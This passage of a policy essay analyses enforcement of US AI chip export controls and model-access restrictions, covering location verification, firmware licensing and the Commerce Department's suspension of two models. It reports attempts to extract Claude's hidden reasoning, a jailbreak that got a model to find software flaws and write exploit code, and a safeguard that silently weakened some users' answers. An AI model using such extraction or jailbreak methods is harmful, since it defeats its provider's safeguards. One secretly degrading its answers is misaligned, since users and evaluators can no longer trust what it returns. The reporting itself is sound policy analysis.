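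The checks still depend on the honesty of a data centre operator that may earn most of its income from the customers it is supposed to refuse, and on its skill in tracing ownership through several countries. They cover who the customer is but not what it computes. A Chinese customer could also stay under the threshold by splitting its compute between separate data centres, because BIS adds up compute only across "linked" ones, which share work as if they were one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS would count them together, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers.

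The Remote Access Security Act would settle the doubts about BIS's legal power to make this rule, but it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Nvidia now supports giving the rule an explicit basis in law, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Congress may instead provide that basis through the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on chip exports. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, leaders of both chambers have agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill, and it has its own provisions against Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

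### Paying insiders to report

An enforcement case needs the names of the companies and people involved and the serial numbers of the chips. Inspectors rarely find this evidence, but an employee of a smuggler, distributor or data centre may have all of it. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to pay whistleblowers for such evidence, as it already does for violations of securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to CNAS, the SEC has paid out over $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion.

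The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced with bipartisan support in April 2025, would create a similar programme for export violations. It is not one of the three chip bills that Congress is adding to the defence bill.

At the SEC's rates, an informant in a case that ended in a $240 million penalty would receive between $24 million and $72 million. Brokers would have to worry that any clerk or driver who knew what was in the crates might report them. But the government can share only what it collects, and it may collect nothing from a shell company with no assets. A reward programme would therefore work best on employees of established firms with American business. People inside China would also risk punishment by their own government for helping.

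Investigators also have to follow up on tips, and BIS already has more leads than it can pursue. Grunewald and Fist suggest that Congress also allow private lawsuits on the government's behalf, in which the person who sues keeps part of the penalty. Private lawyers would then do some of the work, at least when the defendant can afford a penalty.

### Location verification

A chip's maker can also check the chip's approximate location remotely. Modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns an authenticated reply, and the server measures the round-trip time. Researchers have demonstrated this on Nvidia's H100.

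A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Each millisecond of the round trip therefore allows at most 100 km of distance. (Even a direct radio link, which is faster than fibre, would raise the limit for 10 milliseconds only to 1,500 km.)

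If the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip isn't in Shenzhen or anywhere else in mainland China.

The test can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because delay can be added but not removed. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen or a short drive from the server on a congested network. Officials would therefore have to treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of smuggling.

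The test is also harder to pass near a border. If a landmark server is 100 km from China, a chip must reply within 1 millisecond to show that it is outside China. Cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays, so an honest customer's chip might fail. More servers close to the data centres would reduce these false alarms.

A location check works only if the chipmaker supplies the software, customers leave it running, and somebody trustworthy operates the landmark servers. A chip can't reply if its owner has disconnected it, and an attacker who copied a chip's secret key could fake its replies from somewhere else. The check also doesn't detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where it should be.

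Still, BIS can inspect only a small sample of sites, whereas a location verification server can test every connected chip every day. When a chip fails the test, its serial number also leads to the exporter and the buyer. In the hypothetical calculation above, location verification would therefore raise both the share of breaches that the authorities notice and the share they can attribute. Grunewald and Fist think BIS could start without a new law by requiring periodic proof that a chip is outside China as a condition of its export licence.

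### Nvidia's offer

Nvidia long resisted chip tracking. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed mandatory tracking as untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the tracking bill with Huizenga, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

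On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which verifies which chips a provider has and where they are so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is unworkable.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is not many compared with the roughly 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist estimate were smuggled to China in 2024 alone, though they stress that the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In their model, smugglers use two main routes. Some run real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk and send part of the stock on to China. Nvidia's new requirement for cloud providers could catch them, but it wouldn't affect smugglers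 who use shell companies to buy smaller quantities from resellers.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the government to go further than Nvidia has, and says "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The Chip Security Act would come close to requiring this. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, backs the bill and expects it to make export controls more effective. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026.

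The *Chip Security Act* has become much more flexible since it was introduced in May 2025. The original version (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to write a final rule. Exported data-centre chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. This could be a location test, regular inspections, or regular statements from an American company that it still controls all its chips. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and require companies to report any chip that fails its check or shows signs of tampering.

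As of 4 December 2026 the bill is not law, but it probably will be soon. People who spoke to Eastland said that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill, that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that the text had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Chip companies object partly to the cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government itself would spend only $12 million by 2031, enough for ten more employees at BIS. But it doesn't estimate what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms, because the law on such estimates doesn't treat the conditions of an export licence as a new burden. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, gave a more useful reply when it concluded in September that location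 tests were the cheapest of the permitted methods.

Another objection is that software reporting to an outside server gives attackers a new way to break in. Huizenga's text directs the department to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms later. It also states that nothing in the bill directs the department to require physical changes to the hardware, a mechanism that limits where a chip works, or a "kill switch". A software-only mechanism is cheaper and less alarming to customers, but probably easier to tamper with.

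Customers' trust is harder to guarantee. A foreign company may not want American officials to keep a record of its equipment, and could eventually buy chips from someone else. To address this, Huizenga would let the department adapt its rules to foreign privacy laws, study the competition every year and waive the requirements if they place an "undue burden" on American competitiveness. These concessions could weaken the bill considerably. A company that chose inspections over location tests would rely on the method that the Malaysian broker had prepared for, and a department that disliked the law could use the waiver freely.

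### When officials already know

Detection leads to punishment only if officials act on it. The Commerce Department says it began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company, in 2024, and that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with export control law. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Treasury and three other parts of the government had supported the listing, and referred questions about the delay to Commerce. RedState quotes a former official who described "an inexplicable refusal to use the tools at their disposal". Location data might have shortened the investigation, but Commerce would still have had to decide whether to list the company.

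CBO expects the Chip Security Act to expose "very few additional people and entities" to penalties. Tracking may deter so many smugglers that few remain to punish, but CBO doesn't give that as the reason, and its estimate is equally consistent with a law that changes little. The bill also wouldn't give officials a way to disable a diverted chip. If a chip sold to a Malaysian company stopped responding, officials would know its serial number and buyer, but whoever had the chip could keep using it.

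## The case for blocking evasion by design

Advocates of blocking evasion by design want smuggled chips to stop working, not just to be easier to find. They apply the same reasoning to AI models, where a provider can reduce the value of whatever an evader copies.

Blocking reduces the gain from evasion. Suppose smuggled chips soon stopped working, so that the hypothetical evader described earlier gained 10 instead of 50. The break-even chance of punishment would fall from about 14% to 10/310, or 3.2%, so the original 5% risk would make evasion unprofitable without new inspectors or heavier fines. If the chips never worked at all, the government wouldn't need to punish anyone.

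### A chip that needs a licence to run

In January 2024, separate reports from the RAND Corporation and CNAS (2024) proposed offline licensing, in which a chip works only with an up-to-date digital licence. A few months later, Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. A chipmaker could deliver this version by updating the firmware, the low-level software built into a device.

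Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a number and allows a set amount of use, measured in clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). A regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip holds a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, about the speed of an H100, would use that up in a week. The chip goes through these steps:

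1. On starting, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Altered firmware won't run.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence that has a genuine signature, names this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has already used.
3. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing. If it finds one, it permanently records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to a meter.
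4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops and returns to step 2.

None of this requires an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could email a list of chips to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

Offline licensing still depends on detection. A front company that passed for an honest cloud provider could keep collecting licences for chips it had already sent to China, until an inspection or a location check showed they were missing. The regulator could then disable the chips without seizing them, which a government can't do today.

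Shorter licences would stop a smuggled chip sooner, but the chip would need more memory to record them. Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of secure memory for recording used licences. If a chip had 100 such bits, used one per licence and had to last five years, each licence would need to cover about 18 days. A smuggled chip could then run for up to 18 days after the regulator cut it off, or longer if its owner had saved up licences.

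Petrie estimated in 2024 that the firmware could be ready within a year, and noted that Nvidia's documents suggest the H100 has the necessary security features. No AI chipmaker appears to have adopted the idea, but there is a commercial precedent. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that Intel already sells processors with features it can activate later.

### Limits on the size of a training run

A licence of this kind controls who uses a chip but not what they use it for, so a licensed company could still train a model above a compute cap. Giving each chip its own FLOP limit wouldn't help much. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days, but each would have done only a thousandth of the work. Their meters would show the same totals if they had spent those days on a thousand unrelated small jobs.

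To tell these cases apart, the chips have to track their combined computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a design that seals each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small supervising processor. Whenever a chip passes an intermediate result to another, the supervisor attaches a "receipt" for the computing that went into it. The supervisors add up the receipts to track the total computing used for the model, and halt the run before it exceeds the cap. A developer might still disguise one large run as many small ones, so the paper also considers limits on how many chips can work together. But it cites Google DeepMind research in which developers trained models across chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them, which makes limits on connections less useful.

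The same paper describes model locking, in which chips encrypt a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that the model runs only on approved hardware. A thief would get a useless file, though the original developer could still misuse the model.

| Mechanism | What it blocks | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location verification | Nothing directly, but it exposes diverted chips | In use on some Nvidia chips |
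| Offline licensing in firmware | Use of a chip without a current licence | Proposed |
| Licence checks built into the chip's circuits | The same, with better protection against tampering | Proposed |
| FLOP limits with receipts | Training runs above a cap | Proposed, and probably years away |
| Model locking | Use of a model outside approved hardware | Proposed |

In 2025 US Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Infobae reports that he will try again in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

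### Making copied outputs less useful

AI companies have made more progress in designing models to block evasion than chipmakers have with hardware. Distillers especially want a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before an answer, because they can train their own model to imitate it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning from its outputs.

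Providers therefore hide their models' reasoning. ChatGPT shows users only summaries, as the blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* explains. Companies that connect their own software to a model receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with each new message so that the model can continue from it.

Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but a user could still get Claude to reveal it by altering the earlier part of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's servers now check that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and return an error if anything has changed. Anthropic began with accounts created from 31 August 2026, where it sees the most abuse, and applies the check to every account on its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several models, only the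 account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, which makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue from a new account.

This also burdens some lawful customers. Many programs shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through, and their developers may have to rewrite the programs. They can instead let the system discard the reasoning, but Claude may then generate much more text, which they pay for.

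A distiller can still copy a model's answers when its reasoning is hidden. MiniMax's campaign targeted Claude's coding and tool use, which are valuable even without the reasoning behind them. The delay to Z.AI's flagship model suggests that American safeguards have had some effect, but it is hard to tell how much of that effect came from hiding reasoning and how much from closing accounts.

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic also made some answers worse without telling the user. Accounts differ on who was affected. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reported that the hidden safeguard altered answers to suspected distillers. According to the online post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, suspected distillers were openly switched to a weaker model, and only people doing AI research got silently weakened answers. Researchers objected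 that they could no longer trust their own tests of the model, and Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. I expect secrecy to help against distillers, who can't discard bad training data if they don't know which data is bad, but it also keeps honest researchers from knowing which of their test results to discard.

### Vetted access

Anthropic restricts its most dangerous capabilities to customers it has vetted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable was for general use, and automated classifiers blocked requests that appeared to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Someone who opened a false account would get Fable at best. The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster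 DW.

But vetting can fail. In April several outsiders reportedly gained access to the first Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced it, helped by details from a data breach at another company. Safeguards can fail too. Techniques for bypassing them are called jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. A jailbreak led to the most drastic case of blocking so far.

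### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from both models reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

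The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most likely legal basis was a power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department often uses this power to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, but had never used it so broadly.

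In its statement that evening, Anthropic said it would comply but objected that a product used by hundreds of millions of people was being recalled over one narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to its competitors would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. Chief executive Dario Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

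On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", citing BIS's evaluation of the risk of diversion (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

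The suspension stopped evasion completely, because a false identity can't give anyone access to a model that nobody can use. But it may have protected very little. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that finding is right, the government cut off lawful users to block something a foreign attacker could get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

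Some of the burdens remained after the suspension ended. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that some users complained within days that Fable had become worse. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and a share of its compute for testing.

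A reliable nationality check would have spared American users but not lawful foreign customers or Anthropic's foreign staff. Offline licensing could be more selective because each licence applies to a single chip, but a regulator would still have to decide which owners to trust.

### The kill-switch dispute

Nvidia opposes any built-in means of disabling its chips. In August 2025 its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and pointed out that Nvidia processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to read messages. According to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), the company accepts optional software that can lock or wipe a device, because users can turn it off and engineers can repair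 it.

This objection is stronger against a remote switch than against offline licensing. A hacker can't send a licensed chip a signal to stop, because no such signal exists. Scanners wouldn't need licences if the rule covered only data-centre chips. A thief who stole the regulator's key could forge licences, but Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each one. Nvidia's chips already depend on the secret key that signs their firmware, and anyone who stole it could make malicious firmware look genuine. A later CNAS report (2024) adds that hardware controls can protect customers, and cites the security module in iPhones, which helps deter theft.

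A failure at the licensing office is harder to guard against. If a cyberattack or a political quarrel stopped the office from issuing licences, lawful data centres would shut down as their licences ran out. Longer licences would give these data centres more time, but would also give smugglers more time.

Foreign customers may also doubt that Washington would use this power fairly. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the act requires no kill switch, but some critics worry about later requirements. An earlier version of the bill would have told the Commerce Department to study whether chips needed further controls, possibly including a kill switch, according to Center for Cybersecurity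 Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Foster now plans to require operating licences. Since June 2026, foreign buyers have also known that Washington can cut them off from an American AI product on a Friday evening without publishing a reason.

Advocates would offer those buyers something in return. The rebuilding.tech paper *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes tightening export rules only for less secure chips, and Petrie suggests chipmakers could sell licensed chips to customers who can't buy them now. Such offers seem more promising in Malaysia than in China, since Congress is about to restrict sales to China further and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there.

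### Tampering and older chips

A company that expects inspectors has to hide any tampering, but a Chinese laboratory with smuggled chips can take them apart openly. Petrie concedes that a determined owner could defeat the firmware version by physically attacking the chip, but thinks this may take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A software flaw would be more serious, because an attacker who found one could use it on 10,000 chips almost as easily as on one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate licence checks into each chip's circuits, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them.

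That protection would exist only in new chips, and in 2024 Petrie expected a hardware version to take two to four years. A firmware update could reach some older chips sooner. Governments could require the update or make it a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. But buyers of smuggled chips have no warranty to lose and good reason to refuse the update. The chips already smuggled into China, perhaps 140,000 in 2024 alone, would therefore keep working until they wore out or became obsolete.

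## The case that evasion will outrun enforcement

Heavier penalties, more inspectors and licensed chips all take years to arrange, and sceptics of enforcement argue that evaders will adapt faster. A restriction continues to burden lawful customers after it has stopped hindering evaders. If evaders can find a way round it quickly, the government would do better to narrow the restriction, redesign it or drop it.

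The history of American chip controls partly supports this argument. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that combined high computing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with two chips it could lawfully sell to China, the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as the restricted versions but had slower connections. BIS took a year to restrict those as well. By then Chinese customers had bought roughly 237,500 of them, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a tally by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20, which was also lawful to export, and sold China about 1.5 million before the sales stopped in April 2025.

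### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia opposes many chip controls mainly because it thinks they speed up Chinese chipmaking, not because it thinks smugglers will defeat them. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and argued that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. Its spokesman John Rizzo said in 2025 that the size and complexity of data centres make smuggling "extremely difficult and risky", and that Nvidia doesn't support or repair restricted products (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

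China now makes a lot of AI chips. ChinaTalk estimates the total so far at about 904,000 H100e, of which Huawei supplied some 700,000, though it is unclear whether the chips perform as well as their makers promise. It is also hard to tell how much of this output the controls caused. Beijing has reportedly told Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips instead of foreign ones. If it would have done so even without the controls, selling China more Nvidia chips would not have slowed Huawei much.

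Nvidia denies that large-scale smuggling is practical. If that is right, smugglers aren't defeating the chip controls, so an opponent of the controls can't rely on both Nvidia's denial and the claim that smuggling defeats them. The denial looks like the weaker of the two, since ChinaTalk's median estimate is that smugglers have brought in 452,000 H100e. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, describes the smuggling networks as organised and adaptive, and expects them to move to new countries and methods.

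An intermediate position is that smugglers may deliver many chips, but their buyers may struggle to run them in large clusters without Nvidia's help. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how easily other engineers can repair the hardware. If they can't, the controls are still partly effective, so this position doesn't support dropping them.

### A grey market with many customers

The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026) makes a different argument, about access to models, in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Resellers in China sell access to Claude to students, programmers and hobbyists, often for 70 to 90% less than the official price. Some also sell records of these customers' conversations to AI developers, who can use them for distillation. The data is a by-product of a market that does not depend on the developers, so the resellers would still have customers even if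 a government deterred every Chinese laboratory from opening false accounts.

Uren expects this market to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban. Uren thinks the June suspension of Fable and Mythos probably would have prevented distillation, but only because it kept almost everyone from using the models.

The evidence since July is mixed. Anthropic's count of suspected distillation exchanges has risen steeply, as Uren would predict, but American safeguards helped delay Z.AI's flagship model, so a measure well short of a ban seems to have had some effect. Uren thinks acting against named companies is more promising than fighting the whole market. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts this spring, and Alibaba has American investors and business to lose. Uren doubts that Washington will act, because doing so might damage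 relations with China. That doubt is more about the government's willingness to enforce restrictions than its ability to keep up with evasion.

### Buying through Singapore

In July the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that controls that target only named countries and companies already lag behind the market, because a company can change its corporate structure faster than officials can change a list. It compared AI with commercial spyware. When dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control spyware exports, some vendors responded by setting up subsidiaries elsewhere. The Israeli vendor QuaDream used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers.

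Chinese technology groups have bought access to American models in a similar way. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were lawful even though all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's military, because that list mainly restricts what the Pentagon and its suppliers may buy. BIS has also historically held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export, as long as the foreigner can't download it, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

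Each provider therefore sets its own limits. Google allows its services to be used in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its protections, and in June it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic refuses companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they are. If Anthropic turns away a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, the subsidiary can go to another American provider, so Anthropic's stricter policy protects Claude but does little to keep Chinese companies from using American AI.

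BIS's Affiliates Rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed firms, would address part of the subsidiary problem. BIS adopted the rule in September 2025 and suspended it two months later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027, when the rule will take effect unless BIS postpones it again.

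Until then, a company on the Entity List can generally buy through a subsidiary that is not on any list. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that under the Affiliates Rule BIS would add listed companies' stakes together, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another would be covered. A firm would not automatically be covered if a listed company held 49% of it and controlled its board.

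The rule wouldn't by itself have stopped the purchases in Singapore. It extends the Entity List and some other lists but not the Pentagon's, and it restricts exports, while BIS has not usually treated model access as an export. The Atlantic Council wants the government to expand the rule and to require resellers to disclose who ultimately owns their customers. It also wants officials to track the people who run listed companies, since they can resurface at new ones. It says it isn't arguing for abandoning controls. It partly shares Uren's diagnosis but concludes that the government should regulate more of the market.

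### Renting chips outside China

Renting compute has probably weakened the chip controls more than smuggling has. BIS first advised in 2009 that renting out compute did not count as exporting. The table shows ChinaTalk's estimates of where China's compute came from before BIS restricted renting in November 2026.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
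| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

On these figures, perfect enforcement against smuggling would have removed about 16% of China's compute. Data centres abroad supplied 36%, more than the Institute for Progress's estimate of up to a quarter.

To estimate compute used abroad, ChinaTalk gave each known project a range of possible sizes. The most important project was a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in other regions, applied a multiplier for undiscovered projects, and ran a simulation that drew values at random from these ranges. The multiplier is largely guesswork. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese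 firms, and none would say. A second ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models, also came to about 2.8 million H100e in all. This agreement supports the total but not the division between sources.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use the chips abroad for large training runs, because signals take time to travel to and from China. This objection seems weak, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and a short delay in reaching the engineers matters little.

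John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (quoted in Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A sceptic could quote him to show how slowly the government reacts. But the rule will be harder to adapt to than a list of names. It applies worldwide and depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese group gains nothing by renting in a different country or through a new subsidiary. Holland & Knight point out that it also covers data centre customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company.

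Splitting the compute between unlinked data centres, each below the 758 H100e threshold, wouldn't preserve much of it either. Chinese companies would need more than 1,350 such data centres to rent 1,026,000 H100e. Commerce has also said that it may use import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA.

Evaders could try to use the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an app shows its users. Data centres don't need a licence for compute they provide exclusively for these systems, although somebody must file a report with BIS. The customer checks don't cover what the chips are computing, so officials may find it hard to recognise a false report.

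### Trade politics

Washington agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce. In exchange, Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The truce and the rule's suspension both run through January 10, 2027.

The same concern has affected the Entity List. News came out in June 2026 that the administration was holding back the listings of DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies. By then, BIS had not published any new listings since October 2025, which Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Straits Times. In 2025, officials had also identified dozens of companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities but chose not to list them, so those companies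 had no need to adapt.

But officials' willingness to act can change quickly. In November, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed director, BIS restricted renting AI compute and listed Megaspeed and a subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the renting rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" in response and its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation.

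### Why partial enforcement may be enough

Luck compares the Entity List to whack-a-mole, a comparison sceptics usually make to suggest futility, but concludes that "you've got to keep whacking the moles". Enforcement that doesn't stop all evasion can still be worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, slower and less reliable.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a fixed budget for smuggled chips. Smugglers charge 50% more than the lawful price, so the laboratory can order only two-thirds as many chips. The chips have a useful life of five years but arrive six months late, so the laboratory loses a tenth of that life. Customs officers also seize one shipment in ten, and the laboratory doesn't get its money back. Even though nine shipments in ten get through, the laboratory receives only 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 54%, of the compute that a lawful buyer would get for the same money.

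These numbers are invented, and the market for Claude doesn't fit them. If buyers pay 70 to 90% less than lawful customers, the restriction hasn't made access expensive, though the product is less reliable because some resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model. Evaders can also replace accounts within hours, whereas a new data centre can take years to build. Sceptics therefore have a stronger case about model access than about large computing clusters.

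Partial enforcement also suits some aims better than others. If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, each chip that China doesn't get helps. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that China has access to about 14% of the world's AI compute, although the United States would probably have a large lead even without controls. Partial enforcement of a worldwide compute cap would reduce the danger that the cap's supporters fear by making very large training runs rarer and more expensive, but one successful evader could still cause a catastrophe.

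### Evidence that would separate the two sides

The number of prosecutions won't show whether evasion is outrunning enforcement. Sceptics expect smuggling to continue and advocates of enforcement expect officials to catch more of it, so both would predict more prosecutions.

The November rule offers a better test. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Suppose Chinese companies' use of chips abroad then falls by 600,000 H100e. If smuggling rises by 100,000 H100e in response, the rule will have removed most of that compute. If smuggling and Chinese chip production together rise by 550,000 H100e more than they otherwise would have, they will have replaced nearly all of it, and the sceptics will have been right. Outsiders could not measure this today, but it would help if BIS collected the records that exporters must now keep on data centres'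 customers and published totals.

If Nvidia's argument is right, Chinese chipmakers will grow more slowly when China can buy American chips. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Nvidia would have a stronger case if the companies had received most of those chips and orders for Huawei's had then fallen. But the approved chips may not have been delivered, and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips could hide the effect of American sales.

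Tracking prices would be the quickest way to tell whether evasion is outrunning enforcement. If smuggled servers or resold Claude accounts become more expensive after a crackdown but return to their old price within weeks, evaders have adapted. If the price stays high for a year, enforcement is working even though people are still buying.

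## Whether would-be evaders know the rules and the penalties

Heavier penalties and a higher chance of being caught deter only people who know about them. Most evaders probably know that a rule exists, because evasion involves hiding a breach, and people rarely hide what they think is allowed. They have much less reason to know how often the authorities catch people like them, or what happens to those who are caught. Research on ordinary crime suggests that their guesses may be far off, and that correcting them can weaken deterrence as well as strengthen it.

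### Beliefs and actual punishment

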